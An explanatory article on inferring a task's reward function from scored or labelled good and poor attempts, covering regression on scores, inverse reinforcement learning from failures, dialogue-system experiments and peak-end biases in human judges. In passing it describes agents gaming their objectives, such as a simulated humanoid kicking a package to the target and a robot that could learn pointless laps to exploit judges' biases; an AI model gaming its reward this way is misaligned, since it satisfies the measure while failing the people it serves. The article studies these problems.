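# Learning a task's objective from labelled examples of good and poor performance

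## What does it mean to learn a task's objective from labelled examples?

Learning an objective from labelled examples is a way to give a machine a goal without writing the goal out. People watch good and bad attempts at a task and mark each one with a verdict or a number. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that scores situations in agreement with those marks, and the machine tries to score well by that rule. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (any system that chooses actions, such as a robot or a game-playing program) improves by seeking numerical rewards. A programmer ordinarily supplies the rewards as a formula, but in this method they come from people's judgements of finished attempts.

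Suppose a household robot makes forty attempts to carry a cup of tea to a table while two members of the household watch. Some cups arrive full, others arrive with half the tea in the saucer, one arrives cold, and one never arrives because the robot hits a door frame. After each attempt, the watchers write down "success" or "failure", or a score out of ten. An attempt together with its mark is a *labelled example*, and the robot has to work out what a good delivery is from these forty examples alone.

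### States, rewards and returns

A *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the angle of the arm, the tilt of the cup, the level of the tea and where the dog is lying. The robot takes an *action*, such as a small turn of the wrist, and a new state follows. A *trajectory* is the record of the states and actions in one attempt, in order (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the last state). A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its action in each state.

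Nobody can assign a worth to every possible state separately, so designers describe states by *features*, which are measured properties such as the millilitres of tea spilled in the last second or whether the cup is standing on the table. A *reward function* gives each state (in some versions, each state and action) a number for how good it is for the task. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, use a simple and common form, a weighted sum of features:

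R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, w₁ is the weight on that feature, and k is the number of features. The *return* of a trajectory adds up the rewards along it, usually shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose the weights are −2 for each millilitre spilled and +10 for a cup on the table, with γ = 0.9. In an attempt of three states, the robot spills nothing, then spills one millilitre, then sets the cup down. The return is 0 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3. If it had spilled five millilitres instead, the return would have been −0.9. The watchers never see these weights and probably could not state them. They give marks, and the algorithm must find weights that account for those marks, in the simplest case by regression. If nobody has hand-picked the features, a neural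 network called a *reward model* can learn from the marks to predict reward.

*Utility* is a related number assigned to a whole outcome. Its size matters as well as its order, so that one can average it over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot can either hurry, which delivers hot tea 99 times in 100 and scalds someone once, or go slowly, which always delivers lukewarm tea. Everyone ranks hot tea above lukewarm tea and lukewarm tea above a scald, but that ranking does not settle which policy is better. If the utilities are 1, 0.8 and −5, hurrying averages 0.94 and is better than going slowly. If the scald's utility is −100 instead, hurrying averages −0.01 and going slowly is better.

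*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot, similar to the imaginary tea robot, that makes espresso. The robot, from the company Physical Intelligence, grinds the beans, tamps them, works a commercial machine and serves the cup. Human raters judge its attempts on several measures of quality, and the researchers combine the judgements into one success label. A double espresso counts as a success if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The label determines the reward at the end of each attempt, which is 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. Every earlier step gets a reward of −1, a penalty for time that the designers chose themselves rather than learning it from the raters. Training on the robot's own attempts, with human corrections to some of them, more than doubled the number of espressos it completed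 in an hour.

### Why not write the objective down?

The tea robot's owners could skip the watching and write a reward by hand, giving ten points for a cup on the table. A robot that sought only those points would have no reason to avoid spills, so they would add a penalty for spilling, then one for cold tea, then one for setting the cup down on a laptop. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute this problem partly to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. The owners can recognise a bad delivery when they see one, but may not be able to list every kind in advance.

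Professionals run into the same trouble. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact with it and pushing it gently to a target. The humanoid kicked or threw the package, both under a reward written by people and under one from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises the reward code. Eureka revises its drafts using numbers such as the success rate, which still counts a package that flies to the target as a success. Lee and colleagues propose adding a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. It scores every subtask between 0 and 1 from videos of each trained policy and describes what went wrong, and the system then rewrites the reward code. The researchers keep the reward as code because learned reward models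 take a lot of computation to run in large simulations and are hard to correct once they have gone wrong.

Concern about the gap between what people mean and what they write predates these systems. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Nate Soares's paper "The value learning problem", describes this concern for a superintelligent machine, which would follow its program even though the program might fit human intentions poorly. Soares considered learning from labelled data as a possible remedy and described open problems with it.

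### Copying, inferring and judging

People can teach a robot by example without labelling anything. The most direct way is behaviour cloning, in which a person steers the arm through several good deliveries and the algorithm fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. This needs no reward function, but Amin and colleagues note that errors compound as the attempt goes on and that the learned policy is at best as good as the demonstrations.

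*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same demonstrations and infers a reward function under which the person's behaviour would be a good choice, then computes a policy for that reward. Burchfiel and colleagues point out that a reward function transfers better than a policy because it still applies when the right actions change. If the table is moved upstairs, the copied arm movements are useless, but the goal of "tea in the cup, cup on the table" still holds. Inferring the reward also helps when the robot cannot do everything the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator carries the cup by hand half the time and on a tray the other half, a robot that cannot manage the tray will fail half its deliveries by copying, but it can use its hand every time if it has inferred that either way is fine.

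Inferring an objective from demonstrations requires assuming that the demonstrator acts more or less effectively towards what they want. If the person steering the arm has a tremor and always spills a little tea, the algorithm may infer that a little tea in the saucer is part of the aim.

Learning from labelled attempts does not require anyone to demonstrate the task. Burchfiel and colleagues describe the expert as a judge, like someone scoring an Olympic performance or a critic rating a dish, and the judge need not be good at the task. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich (2004) had already distinguished tasks that people can demonstrate from tasks that most people can only judge. People read handwriting easily, so they can supply examples of correct behaviour even though they cannot say how they do it. Hardly anyone can play master-level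 chess or run a national power grid efficiently, but people can score attempts at either.

Judging a task can be much easier than doing it, even when the task is mundane. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) had people operate a robot by remote control as it carried a tray of wine glasses from one table to another. Only 50 of 382 attempts (13.1%) succeeded, yet someone with none of the operators' skill could notice a glass hitting the floor. Kang and colleagues trained a policy on the 50 successes, each labelled for how steady the tray had been, and after further rounds of practice the robot succeeded in 42.0% of attempts. A formula, rather than a person, computed the steadiness labels from the tilt of the tray, but the result still shows how far a robot can outperform its operators once their good attempts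 are separated from the rest.

It also doesn't matter much who or what made the attempts. In *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*, by El Asri, Piot and colleagues, any policy, good or bad, can generate the trajectories, and an expert can score old logs, such as last month's recordings of the tea robot.

Leike and colleagues base a research programme on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and an agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The user need not say which movement caused a spill, because the agent has to trace outcomes back to actions. They note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than finding it, although judging an explanation usually is. Burchfiel and colleagues' method requires a near-optimal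 scorer rather than the near-optimal performer that inverse reinforcement learning needs. The score must approximate the sum of the rewards along the attempt, so a judge who scores only the last few seconds does not meet the requirement.

### One task, or everything people value

A reward function for carrying tea captures very little of what the household cares about. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), distinguishes learning a narrow objective like this from *ambitious value learning*. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the term as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function for "what humans care about", so that a system maximising it could make the world better than people could by themselves. A reader objected in the comments that this still leaves a specification problem, because somebody has to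 decide how to interpret inconsistent human behaviour and can decide wrongly. Shah largely agreed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the further difficulty that people never get to demonstrate their attitude towards many of the outcomes they care about.

Shah defines *narrow value learning* as producing behaviour that people want in some narrow domain, without expecting it to generalise to novel circumstances. Examples include imitation and learning from people's preferences between behaviours, the second of which can let a system exceed its supervisor's ability. Narrowness is a matter of degree. A system that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns a person's life goals is much less so. A system that behaved well on every possible input would come close to ambitious value learning.

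Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had drawn the distinction differently in the 2015 Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. His ambitious learner acquires a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes and could keep pursuing them after the person dies. His narrow learner acquires the subgoals and instrumental values (things a person wants for the sake of something else) that the person is pursuing now. For example, it learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. It does not adopt wildly different short-term goals to better serve the person's long-term values.

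Wei Dai asked Shah whether the two definitions of narrow value learning match. Shah's definition includes behaviour cloning and approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would most approve of. Dai suggested that Christiano's definition excludes both, because neither has to learn anybody's goals. Shah agreed about his own definition but doubted that Christiano's excludes them, because a good enough copy of a person would have to learn the person's instrumental goals to be effective. Shah added that he had deliberately used the same term for both definitions because they seemed to point at the same thing.

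Shah's definition restricts where the behaviour has to be good, while Christiano's restricts what sort of goal the system learns. Dai's example of US dollars shows the difference. People value dollars because they buy things, and would stop valuing them if they no longer did. Dai asked how a system that had learned only this instrumental value would find out that dollars had stopped buying things. Shah replied that by default it would not, and that somebody would have to work at keeping it up to date. The tea robot satisfies both definitions, since it works in one domain and a cup of tea is a subgoal for the person who wants it.

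### Two claims

The hope for agents of this narrow kind rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that labelled examples of good and poor performance can supply a task's objective, meaning that the reward function the algorithm infers from them will match the judges' assessments well enough to train a policy the judges would be content with.

The other claim concerns catastrophes, meaning outcomes so bad or irreversible that no later good performance makes up for them. A household robot could cause more of these than anyone could list, such as scalding a child, leaving a cloth on a lit hob or blocking the stairs during a fire. According to this claim, nobody has to list them all if the agent keeps to *familiar situations*, those close enough to the labelled examples, by some stated measure, for the learned reward to be trustworthy. Much then depends on *coverage*, which is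 how well the examples span the states that the policy would visit, and on some way of keeping the agent near the examples, such as a penalty on uncertain actions or a rule to stop and ask.

Versions of the idea have been around for some time. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano defends narrow learning partly because it doesn't need to consider cases radically different from those in training, since a system can keep gathering data and querying its users as conditions change. Taylor et al. (2016) include among their research topics training systems to detect cases that the training data leave badly under-determined and report them to users.

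Either claim could hold without the other. An engineer could write the tea robot's reward by hand and still confine the robot to the kitchen it knows, or could infer an excellent reward from marked deliveries and then let the robot roam the street. If the robot keeps serving half-empty cups in the kitchen where the watchers marked its attempts, the examples failed to teach it the objective. If it serves perfect tea there for a year but then carries a full cup across a floor where a baby has just learned to crawl, on a morning that resembles all the others by the chosen measure, the failure counts against the claim about catastrophes.

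## How do scores for whole attempts become a reward function?

The people watching the tea robot give each attempt one score, but a planner needs a reward for every state the robot might pass through. Linear regression is the simplest way to get those rewards. With enough house sales, regression can estimate how much each feature of a house, such as a garden, contributes to its price. With enough scored attempts at carrying tea, it can likewise estimate how much each measurable event contributes to the score.

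### From scores to weights

The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and assumes that the judge's score v for an attempt equals its discounted return. Writing out the return and collecting the terms that share a weight gives

v = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + wₖψₖ

where ψ₁ = φ₁(s₀) + γφ₁(s₁) + γ²φ₁(s₂) + … is the total of the first feature over the whole attempt, with later moments discounted, and likewise for the other features. The robot's log records every state, so a computer can calculate these totals, and the judge supplies v. Only the weights are unknown. The weights that turn totals into a score also turn the features of a single state into its reward, so a judge who never thinks about individual moments still supplies information about them.

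Suppose the tea robot's features are cups delivered, spills and minutes taken, and ignore discounting (γ = 1). The watchers score three attempts:

| Cups | Spills | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is an equation in the three weights:

3w₁ + 4w₃ = 10
3w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ = 5
w₁ + 2w₃ = 3

The single-cup attempt gives w₁ = 3 − 2w₃. Putting that into the equation for the ten-point attempt gives 9 − 2w₃ = 10, so w₃ = −0.5 and w₁ = 4. The attempt with the spill then gives 12 + w₂ − 1 = 5, so w₂ = −6. A delivered cup adds 4 points, a spill subtracts 6, and each minute subtracts half a point.

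The robot can now evaluate behaviour that nobody has scored. It receives +4 when a cup lands on the table, −6 when it spills and −0.5 for each minute that passes, and a planning or reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total. If walking faster saves two minutes, it gains one point, so it raises the expected total only if it causes less than one extra spill in every six attempts. Burchfiel and colleagues point out that the planning problem needs solving only once, after the regression. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning also has to solve it during the search for the reward, and needs a model of how the demonstrator's actions change the world. Regression on scores needs such a model only for the robot that will act.

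Real judges are less tidy than this. Suppose the robot makes a fourth attempt, delivering two cups in two minutes without a spill. The weights predict a score of 7 and the watchers give it 8. No set of weights now fits all four scores, so the algorithm looks for the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors:

minimise (v₁ − w·ψ(τ₁))² + (v₂ − w·ψ(τ₂))² + … + (vₙ − w·ψ(τₙ))²

Here w·ψ(τ₁) is the score that the weights w predict for trajectory τ₁. If M is the table of feature totals, with one row per attempt, and v is the column of scores, the solution is w = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀv. For the four tea attempts, the weights are about 5 for a cup, −7.67 for a spill and −1.17 for a minute. They match the score of the attempt with the spill and miss each of the others by a third of a point. One extra point from a generous scorer has more than doubled the penalty for a minute, so hurrying to save two minutes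 now raises the average predicted score even if it adds three spills in ten attempts. Four scores are far too few to fit three weights reliably. With more scores, errors in both directions tend to cancel.

The attempts must also differ in ways that let the regression separate one weight from another. If every cup had taken two minutes, the regression could establish only that a cup delivered in two minutes is worth 3 points. Weights of 4 per cup and −0.5 per minute would fit, but so would 1 per cup and +1 per minute, which would reward the robot for taking longer. The inverse in the formula would then not exist. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights to make the solution unique. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squares of the weights, while LASSO penalises their absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. Neither can recover information that the attempts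 do not contain. In this example, a light LASSO penalty would give the tea robot 1.5 points per minute and nothing for delivering a cup.

### Where the method came from

Inferring a reward from a judge instead of a demonstrator goes back at least to 2006. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, Freire da Silva, Reali Costa and Lima had the judge say which of two policies was better, without scoring either. If the judge prefers policy A to policy B, the reward weights w must satisfy w·(ψ_A − ψ_B) > 0, where ψ_A and ψ_B are the feature totals that each policy accumulates on average. Each verdict rules out some weights, and the algorithm uses those that remain to choose further pairs for the judge to compare.

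Freire da Silva and colleagues used a formula with fixed weights to judge three kinds of simulated robot that carried victims out of a building. The features were walking, crossing doorways and using stairs, and in one of the two objectives they tried, the penalty for stairs was seven and a half times the penalty for walking. One robot could neither open doors nor climb stairs. After three questions, the algorithm had found an optimal policy for this robot, with nearly equal weights on all three features. The two more capable robots did worse than they could have done when given those weights, because a robot that never gets through a door cannot provide evidence about the penalty for doors. Weights learned with the robot that could push and pull doors took as many as 28 questions to learn, but they transferred without loss.

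In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (2012), El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin replaced the comparisons with numerical scores, which turned the system of inequalities into a regression. They called the method distance minimisation because it minimises the distance between the scores and the returns. In 2016, Burchfiel and colleagues adopted it under the name DM-IRL, and El Asri and a larger group renamed it score-based inverse reinforcement learning (SBIRL). The two 2016 papers describe the same algorithm and add theorems on how errors in the scores affect the policy.

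A designer could also skip the regression and give the agent the judge's score as a single reward at the end of each attempt. The agent would then have to work out which of its actions had produced the score. *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) compared the two approaches on 600 simulated conversations with a system that recommends restaurants, using scores produced by a formula. Policies trained on the regression's rewards averaged 0.062 by that formula, and policies trained on the final score alone averaged 0.007, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from noise. A related method, which estimates the value of each state and rewards the agent for moving to better ones, averaged 0.13.

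### Crossing a satellite image

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the regression on a navigation task. They divided an overhead photograph into a grid of 45 by 30 squares and labelled every square by hand with a reward: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. Each attempt was a walk across the grid. A program, not a person, scored each walk by adding up the true rewards along it, with discounting, and then changing the total by a random amount. This let the researchers set the amount of noise exactly and compare each learned policy with the best possible one.

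The measure of success was the value of the learned policy divided by the value of the optimal policy, after shifting all the rewards so that the lowest was zero. A perfect policy gets 1, but wandering at random also gets more than zero, because no square has a negative reward after the shift. A result of 0.8 therefore does not mean the robot has learned four-fifths of what there was to learn.

In the easier version, each square had five features, which estimated from its colours how likely it was to be grass, tree, road, dirt or shrub. The walks were random. Even when the noise could reduce a score to zero or double it, nine scored walks were enough to produce a policy almost 0.8 times as good as the optimum. The researchers also rounded the scores to a few evenly spaced levels, like star ratings. With 30 walks and five levels, the average result was still above 0.8 of the optimum.

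The harder version supplied about 63,000 features per square, including the outputs of texture filters and colour histograms at several scales, to mimic a case where nobody knows in advance which measurements matter. Thirty walks are too few to determine 63,000 weights, so the researchers used LASSO regression. With accurate scores, the learned policy still reached more than 0.88 of the optimum after 30 walks. It also did well when noise changed each score by up to an eighth, but noticeably worse with more noise. The regression did not find the true weights, but the weights it found led to similar routes, which is enough for navigating that terrain.

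A transfer test used the left half of the photograph for training and the right half for evaluation. Three simulated walkers with different handicaps supplied the attempts. One got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees, another had a 50% chance of escaping from trees at each try, and the third moved in a random direction half the time. All three also turned the wrong way at a quarter of their steps, an error that a learner copying them would have reproduced. Burchfiel and colleagues report that their learner, which had none of these handicaps, performed well on terrain it had never seen.

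In all these tests, the noise was equally likely to raise or lower a score and was independent from one walk to the next, so it averaged out. But if a human judge always forgives long detours, more scores from that judge would not remove the error.

### Scores against demonstrations

In a 2016 paper, El Asri and colleagues examined whether people who already have recordings of good attempts also need scores, which take work to produce. They used small, randomly generated worlds, each with 100 states and five actions. Each action led at random to one of ten possible next states. Every state had its own reward, drawn between 0 and 1, and its own feature, so the regression had 100 weights to estimate. With a discount factor of 0.9, no attempt could earn more than 10. The simulated judge took the true return, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rounded to the nearest whole number,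 much as a person marks out of ten.

A policy that chose its actions at random generated the attempts, which averaged about 100 steps. Across 50 such worlds, the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one shrank towards zero as the number of scored attempts rose from 100 to 1,000. With the number held at 500, increasing the noise made the results worse on average and more variable between runs.

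They then gave the attempts without scores to two standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that the demonstrator is trying to do well. The demonstrator acted optimally in some states and randomly in the rest, and the researchers varied the proportion. This table shows in how many states the demonstrator had to act optimally before each standard algorithm did as well as regression on scores:

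| Algorithm | With 300 attempts | With 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | about 60% | about 80% |
| SCIRL | about 40% | about 55% |

With more data, demonstrations must be better to match learning from scores, because the regression improves quickly as scores accumulate, while adding more mediocre demonstrations doesn't improve their quality. If the tea robot's owners had a few hundred recordings of a competent person carrying tea, they might not need scores. Recordings of a clumsy robot are of little use to these algorithms without scores. The percentages come from random worlds in which each state has a separate reward, and there is no reason to expect the same figures in a kitchen.

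### Booking an engineer by telephone

In the experiments on telephone booking systems, people judged the calls. The 2012 study used 740 calls to an automated system that booked technicians to repair landlines. After each call, the user filled in a questionnaire that included an overall rating, which the researchers placed on a scale from −1 to 1. They fitted the reward function to 540 calls and checked it on the other 200, where the predicted and actual ratings differed by 0.29 on average.

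Some of the larger errors arose because some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and gave the call a low rating. The system's record showed only that the call had ended in a booking, which usually meant success, so the learned reward function rated these calls highly. It also underrated the successful calls, because good and bad bookings had to share a weight. More ratings could not have fixed this, since the features were identical for the two kinds of call. El Asri and colleagues did not train a policy on this reward function, but a policy rewarded for any booking would not have been rewarded for checking the date.

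*DINASTI* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) describes 1,734 calls collected for a later system from 385 employees of the telecommunications company Orange. The volunteers imagined that their landline had broken, tried to book an engineer using a made-up calendar, and rated the call from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues warn that someone pretending to need an appointment is less committed than someone whose landline really is broken.

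The 2016 paper used these ratings indirectly. El Asri and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that predicts a caller's rating from the number of turns in the conversation, the number of utterances the speech recogniser rejected, the recogniser's average confidence and how well the task was completed. People rated only the original calls. The researchers then simulated new calls for training and for the final test, and used the model to score both.

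In the simulation, the caller and the system each had a random preference score between 0 and 1 for each of 30 time slots, and the caller accepted only their five favourites. The researchers compared the learned policies with a hand-written policy that repeated back what it had heard and accepted any slot the system rated at 0.5 or more. After 15 turns, the hand-written policy accepted any slot.

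| Policy | Satisfaction score | Turns | Rejected utterances | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 calls | 8.37 | 5.57 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 calls | 8.42 | 4.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 calls | 8.45 | 4.78 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here is the caller's preference score for the chosen slot plus half of the system's, so it can reach 1.5, unlike a success rate. The learned policy made calls almost two turns shorter and the satisfaction score went up, but the appointments were about a tenth less valuable. Most of the loss in appointment quality had already happened with 500 training calls, and further data mainly made the calls shorter.

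The ratings measured satisfaction with the whole telephone call, and the appointment was only one part of that. A designer writing the objective by hand would probably have put the appointment first and given brevity less weight. If callers really would accept a slightly less convenient slot in exchange for a shorter conversation, the learned policy is better, and task completion is the wrong measure of success.

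The ratings may not be able to settle this. The volunteers' calendars had exactly one slot that suited both sides, so an appointment was either right or wrong, and their ratings can hardly show how much a slightly less convenient appointment should lower the score. A long call also took up several minutes of their time, while a bad appointment had no consequences for them because no engineer was coming. The learner's state included the system's preference for the slot under discussion but not the caller's, so the reward function could not directly credit a slot that the caller preferred. The experiment does not show how much each of these limitations contributed to the fall in task completion. The score rose by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and no new caller rated the learned policy.

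### When a score is not a sum

All of this assumes that a person's overall score is the discounted sum of the rewards at each step, plus random error. Newer methods have dropped the linear formula but kept the sum. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trains a neural network on attempts people have sorted into ordered classes, and still treats the value of an attempt as a discounted sum of step rewards. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) trains its network on ratings treated both as numbers and as categories.

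When people judge an experience as a whole, they often don't add up its moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people judged someone else's unpleasant experience from discomfort ratings taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. Across the episodes in that experiment, the worst and last moments together accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

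A sum of rewards can reproduce that preference only if R(4) is greater than zero, because the longer series differs from the shorter one only by its final moment at level 4. Discounting changes the size of this term but not its sign. A regression trained on such judgements would wrongly assign a positive reward to moderate discomfort, and an agent that planned with the learned reward function would seek it out.

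Observers who are present judge in a similar way. In a study of colonoscopies that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, doctors and nurses estimated each patient's overall discomfort. Their estimates followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the procedure's length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. In Kahneman and colleagues' own 1993 experiment, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and the other hand for 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

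The tea robot's watchers could easily do the same. After a delivery with a slow start, a dramatic spill and a graceful finish, they may base their score on the spill and the finish and forget the slow start. Discounting makes the mismatch worse because it gives the last steps of a long attempt almost no weight, whereas people give the ending extra weight. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the random worlds, the first 22 steps account for about 90% of the possible return.

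Order also affects how people judge work. Reb and Cropanzano (2007), in *Evaluating Dynamic Performance*, showed people the weekly results of employees over a simulated 26 weeks. Both the average result and the trend strongly affected the overall rating, and people rated improvement above decline. An undiscounted sum of the weekly results is the same in any order.

These effects are common but not universal. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined many studies and found that peaks and endings had a large effect, stronger than the effects of duration, beginnings or trends. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that people's overall ratings after a demanding mental task reflected the average as well as the peak and the end, but not the total. Calmer experiences are different. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine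 outpatient care* cites research on ordinary days in which the time-weighted average feeling best predicted the overall rating and people largely ignored the ending. Carrying tea without an accident is more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy.

An average differs from a sum because it ignores how long an attempt lasts. A delivery that is mildly annoying for ten minutes has the same average as one that is mildly annoying for two. This does not matter if all the attempts last equally long. If their lengths vary and the judges are averaging, the engineer can multiply each score by the attempt's length before fitting the weights.

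Peaks and endings need different features. A feature that is zero until the last state lets the regression weight the ending separately. For peaks, the robot's state can include the size of the worst spill so far, with a penalty for each increase in that size. Without discounting, these penalties add up to a penalty on the worst spill, so the score becomes a sum again.

However, a reward function that fits the watchers' scores more closely may not give the household a better robot. Kahneman and colleagues regard the students' choice of the longer trial as a mistake, and doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel. If the reward function accurately models the same habit in the watchers, the robot could learn to follow a bad spill with a very smooth but unnecessary lap of the kitchen.

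## What do examples of poor performance add?

Only one of the three attempts in the first regression example included a spill, and the robot needed that attempt to estimate the penalty for spilling. Without it, a penalty of 0, 6 or 60 points would have fitted the scores equally well. Poor attempts can matter even more when the algorithm has no scores and has to infer the objective from behaviour.

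Good behaviour is usually consistent with many objectives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a dog sleeps in the tea robot's living room, well away from the route people take when demonstrating a delivery. The demonstrations can be explained by a reward function that ignores the dog, one that deducts five points for treading on it, or one that deducts a thousand.

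Another recording starts on the other side of the room, with the dog on the straight line to the table. The robot takes that line, treads on the dog and arrives in two minutes, and the watchers mark the attempt as a failure. Going round the dog would have taken three minutes. If the reward function deducts half a point per minute, and the watchers would have preferred the detour, then the penalty for treading on the dog must be more than half a point. The failure rules out every reward function with a smaller penalty.

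### Moving away from failures

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) introduces IRLF, an algorithm that infers a reward function from both successful and failed demonstrations. IRLF extends maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses only successful ones.

That method compares policies by their feature totals. Let μₖ(π) be the average total of feature k in an attempt by policy π, such as the average number of spills, and let mₖ be the same average over the successful demonstrations. Many policies satisfy μₖ(π) = mₖ for every feature. The method picks the matching policy with the highest entropy, whose actions are as random as the matching allows. This assumes as little as possible beyond the averages. "Causal" means each action can depend only on what has already happened. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*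 (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues explain that an earlier version lacked this restriction and could favour parts of the environment simply because they were unpredictable.

Each matching condition gets a weight wₖ, and these weights turn out to be the reward weights. For given weights, the policy follows from three equations:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + average of V(s′) over possible next states s′
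V(s) = log of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions a
π(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Better actions get higher probabilities, but every action keeps a nonzero probability. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the policy takes the better one 73% of the time. The algorithm then compares the policy's feature totals with the demonstrators'. If the policy spills more than they did, the algorithm lowers the weight on spilling, computes a new policy and repeats.

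Failures are harder to use than successes because there are many ways to be unlike a failure. Shiarlis and colleagues considered requiring the policy's total for each feature to differ from the failures' total by some margin. The permitted values would then lie on either side of a gap, and no linear constraint can describe that. Instead, they defined zₖ as the difference between the policy's total for feature k and the failures' average total fₖ, with the policy starting where the failed attempts started. The algorithm still matches the successes, but now maximises

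entropy + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

The middle term rewards distance from the failures, and the last one keeps the numbers θₖ from growing too large. Solving for the best values gives each feature an extra reward weight:

extra weight on feature k = (μₖ(π) − fₖ) / λ

If the failed deliveries averaged 1.2 spills, the current policy averages 0.2, and λ is 2, the extra weight on spills is −0.5. If failed and successful deliveries took equally long, the extra weight on time is close to zero once the policy matches the successes. The algorithm can therefore use attempts that went wrong in only one respect. The final reward adds the extra weights to the ordinary ones, so the three planning equations stay the same and there is little extra computation.

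Osa and colleagues explain that the original problem is convex, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. Shiarlis and colleagues do not show that this remains true when failures are added, and in general it doesn't. For any given zₖ the best θₖ is zₖ/λ, which turns the added terms into Σ zₖ²/(2λ). This sum is convex, while the entropy being maximized is concave. If λ is large enough, the sum curves so little that the problem stays convex. If λ is small, there may be several local solutions. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and lowers it each round until it reaches a fixed minimum. Shiarlis and colleagues introduced this schedule to stop the policy from oscillating, because the ordinary weights change gradually while the extra weights jump.

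They first tested IRLF on a simulated robot that had to reach a target on a grid with a moving obstacle. Programs generated both kinds of demonstration from five starting positions, and the researchers varied what the programs were trying to do:

| Scenario | Aim of the successful program | Aim of the failing program | Effect of adding the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Better at the task |
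| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target | Better at the task |
| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Better at the task, and fewer collisions |

Shiarlis and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and present the results as learning curves. In the complementary scenario, the successful demonstrations did not show that the obstacle should be avoided, yet IRLF scored lower than they did on the failing program's objective. In the contrasting scenario, the reward function learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, while the one learned from both successes and failures was low there. IRLF kept its lead in this scenario even when the successful demonstrations came from 2,000 starting positions and the failures still came from five.

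In a simulated factory with 512 states and ten actions, the successful program assigned a value of 0.4 to joined parts and 0.1 to a clean first part. The failing program assigned −2 to joined parts and 1 to a clean first part, so it kept cleaning the first part and avoided joining the parts. Over 15 runs, IRLF learned a policy almost as good as the successful program's.

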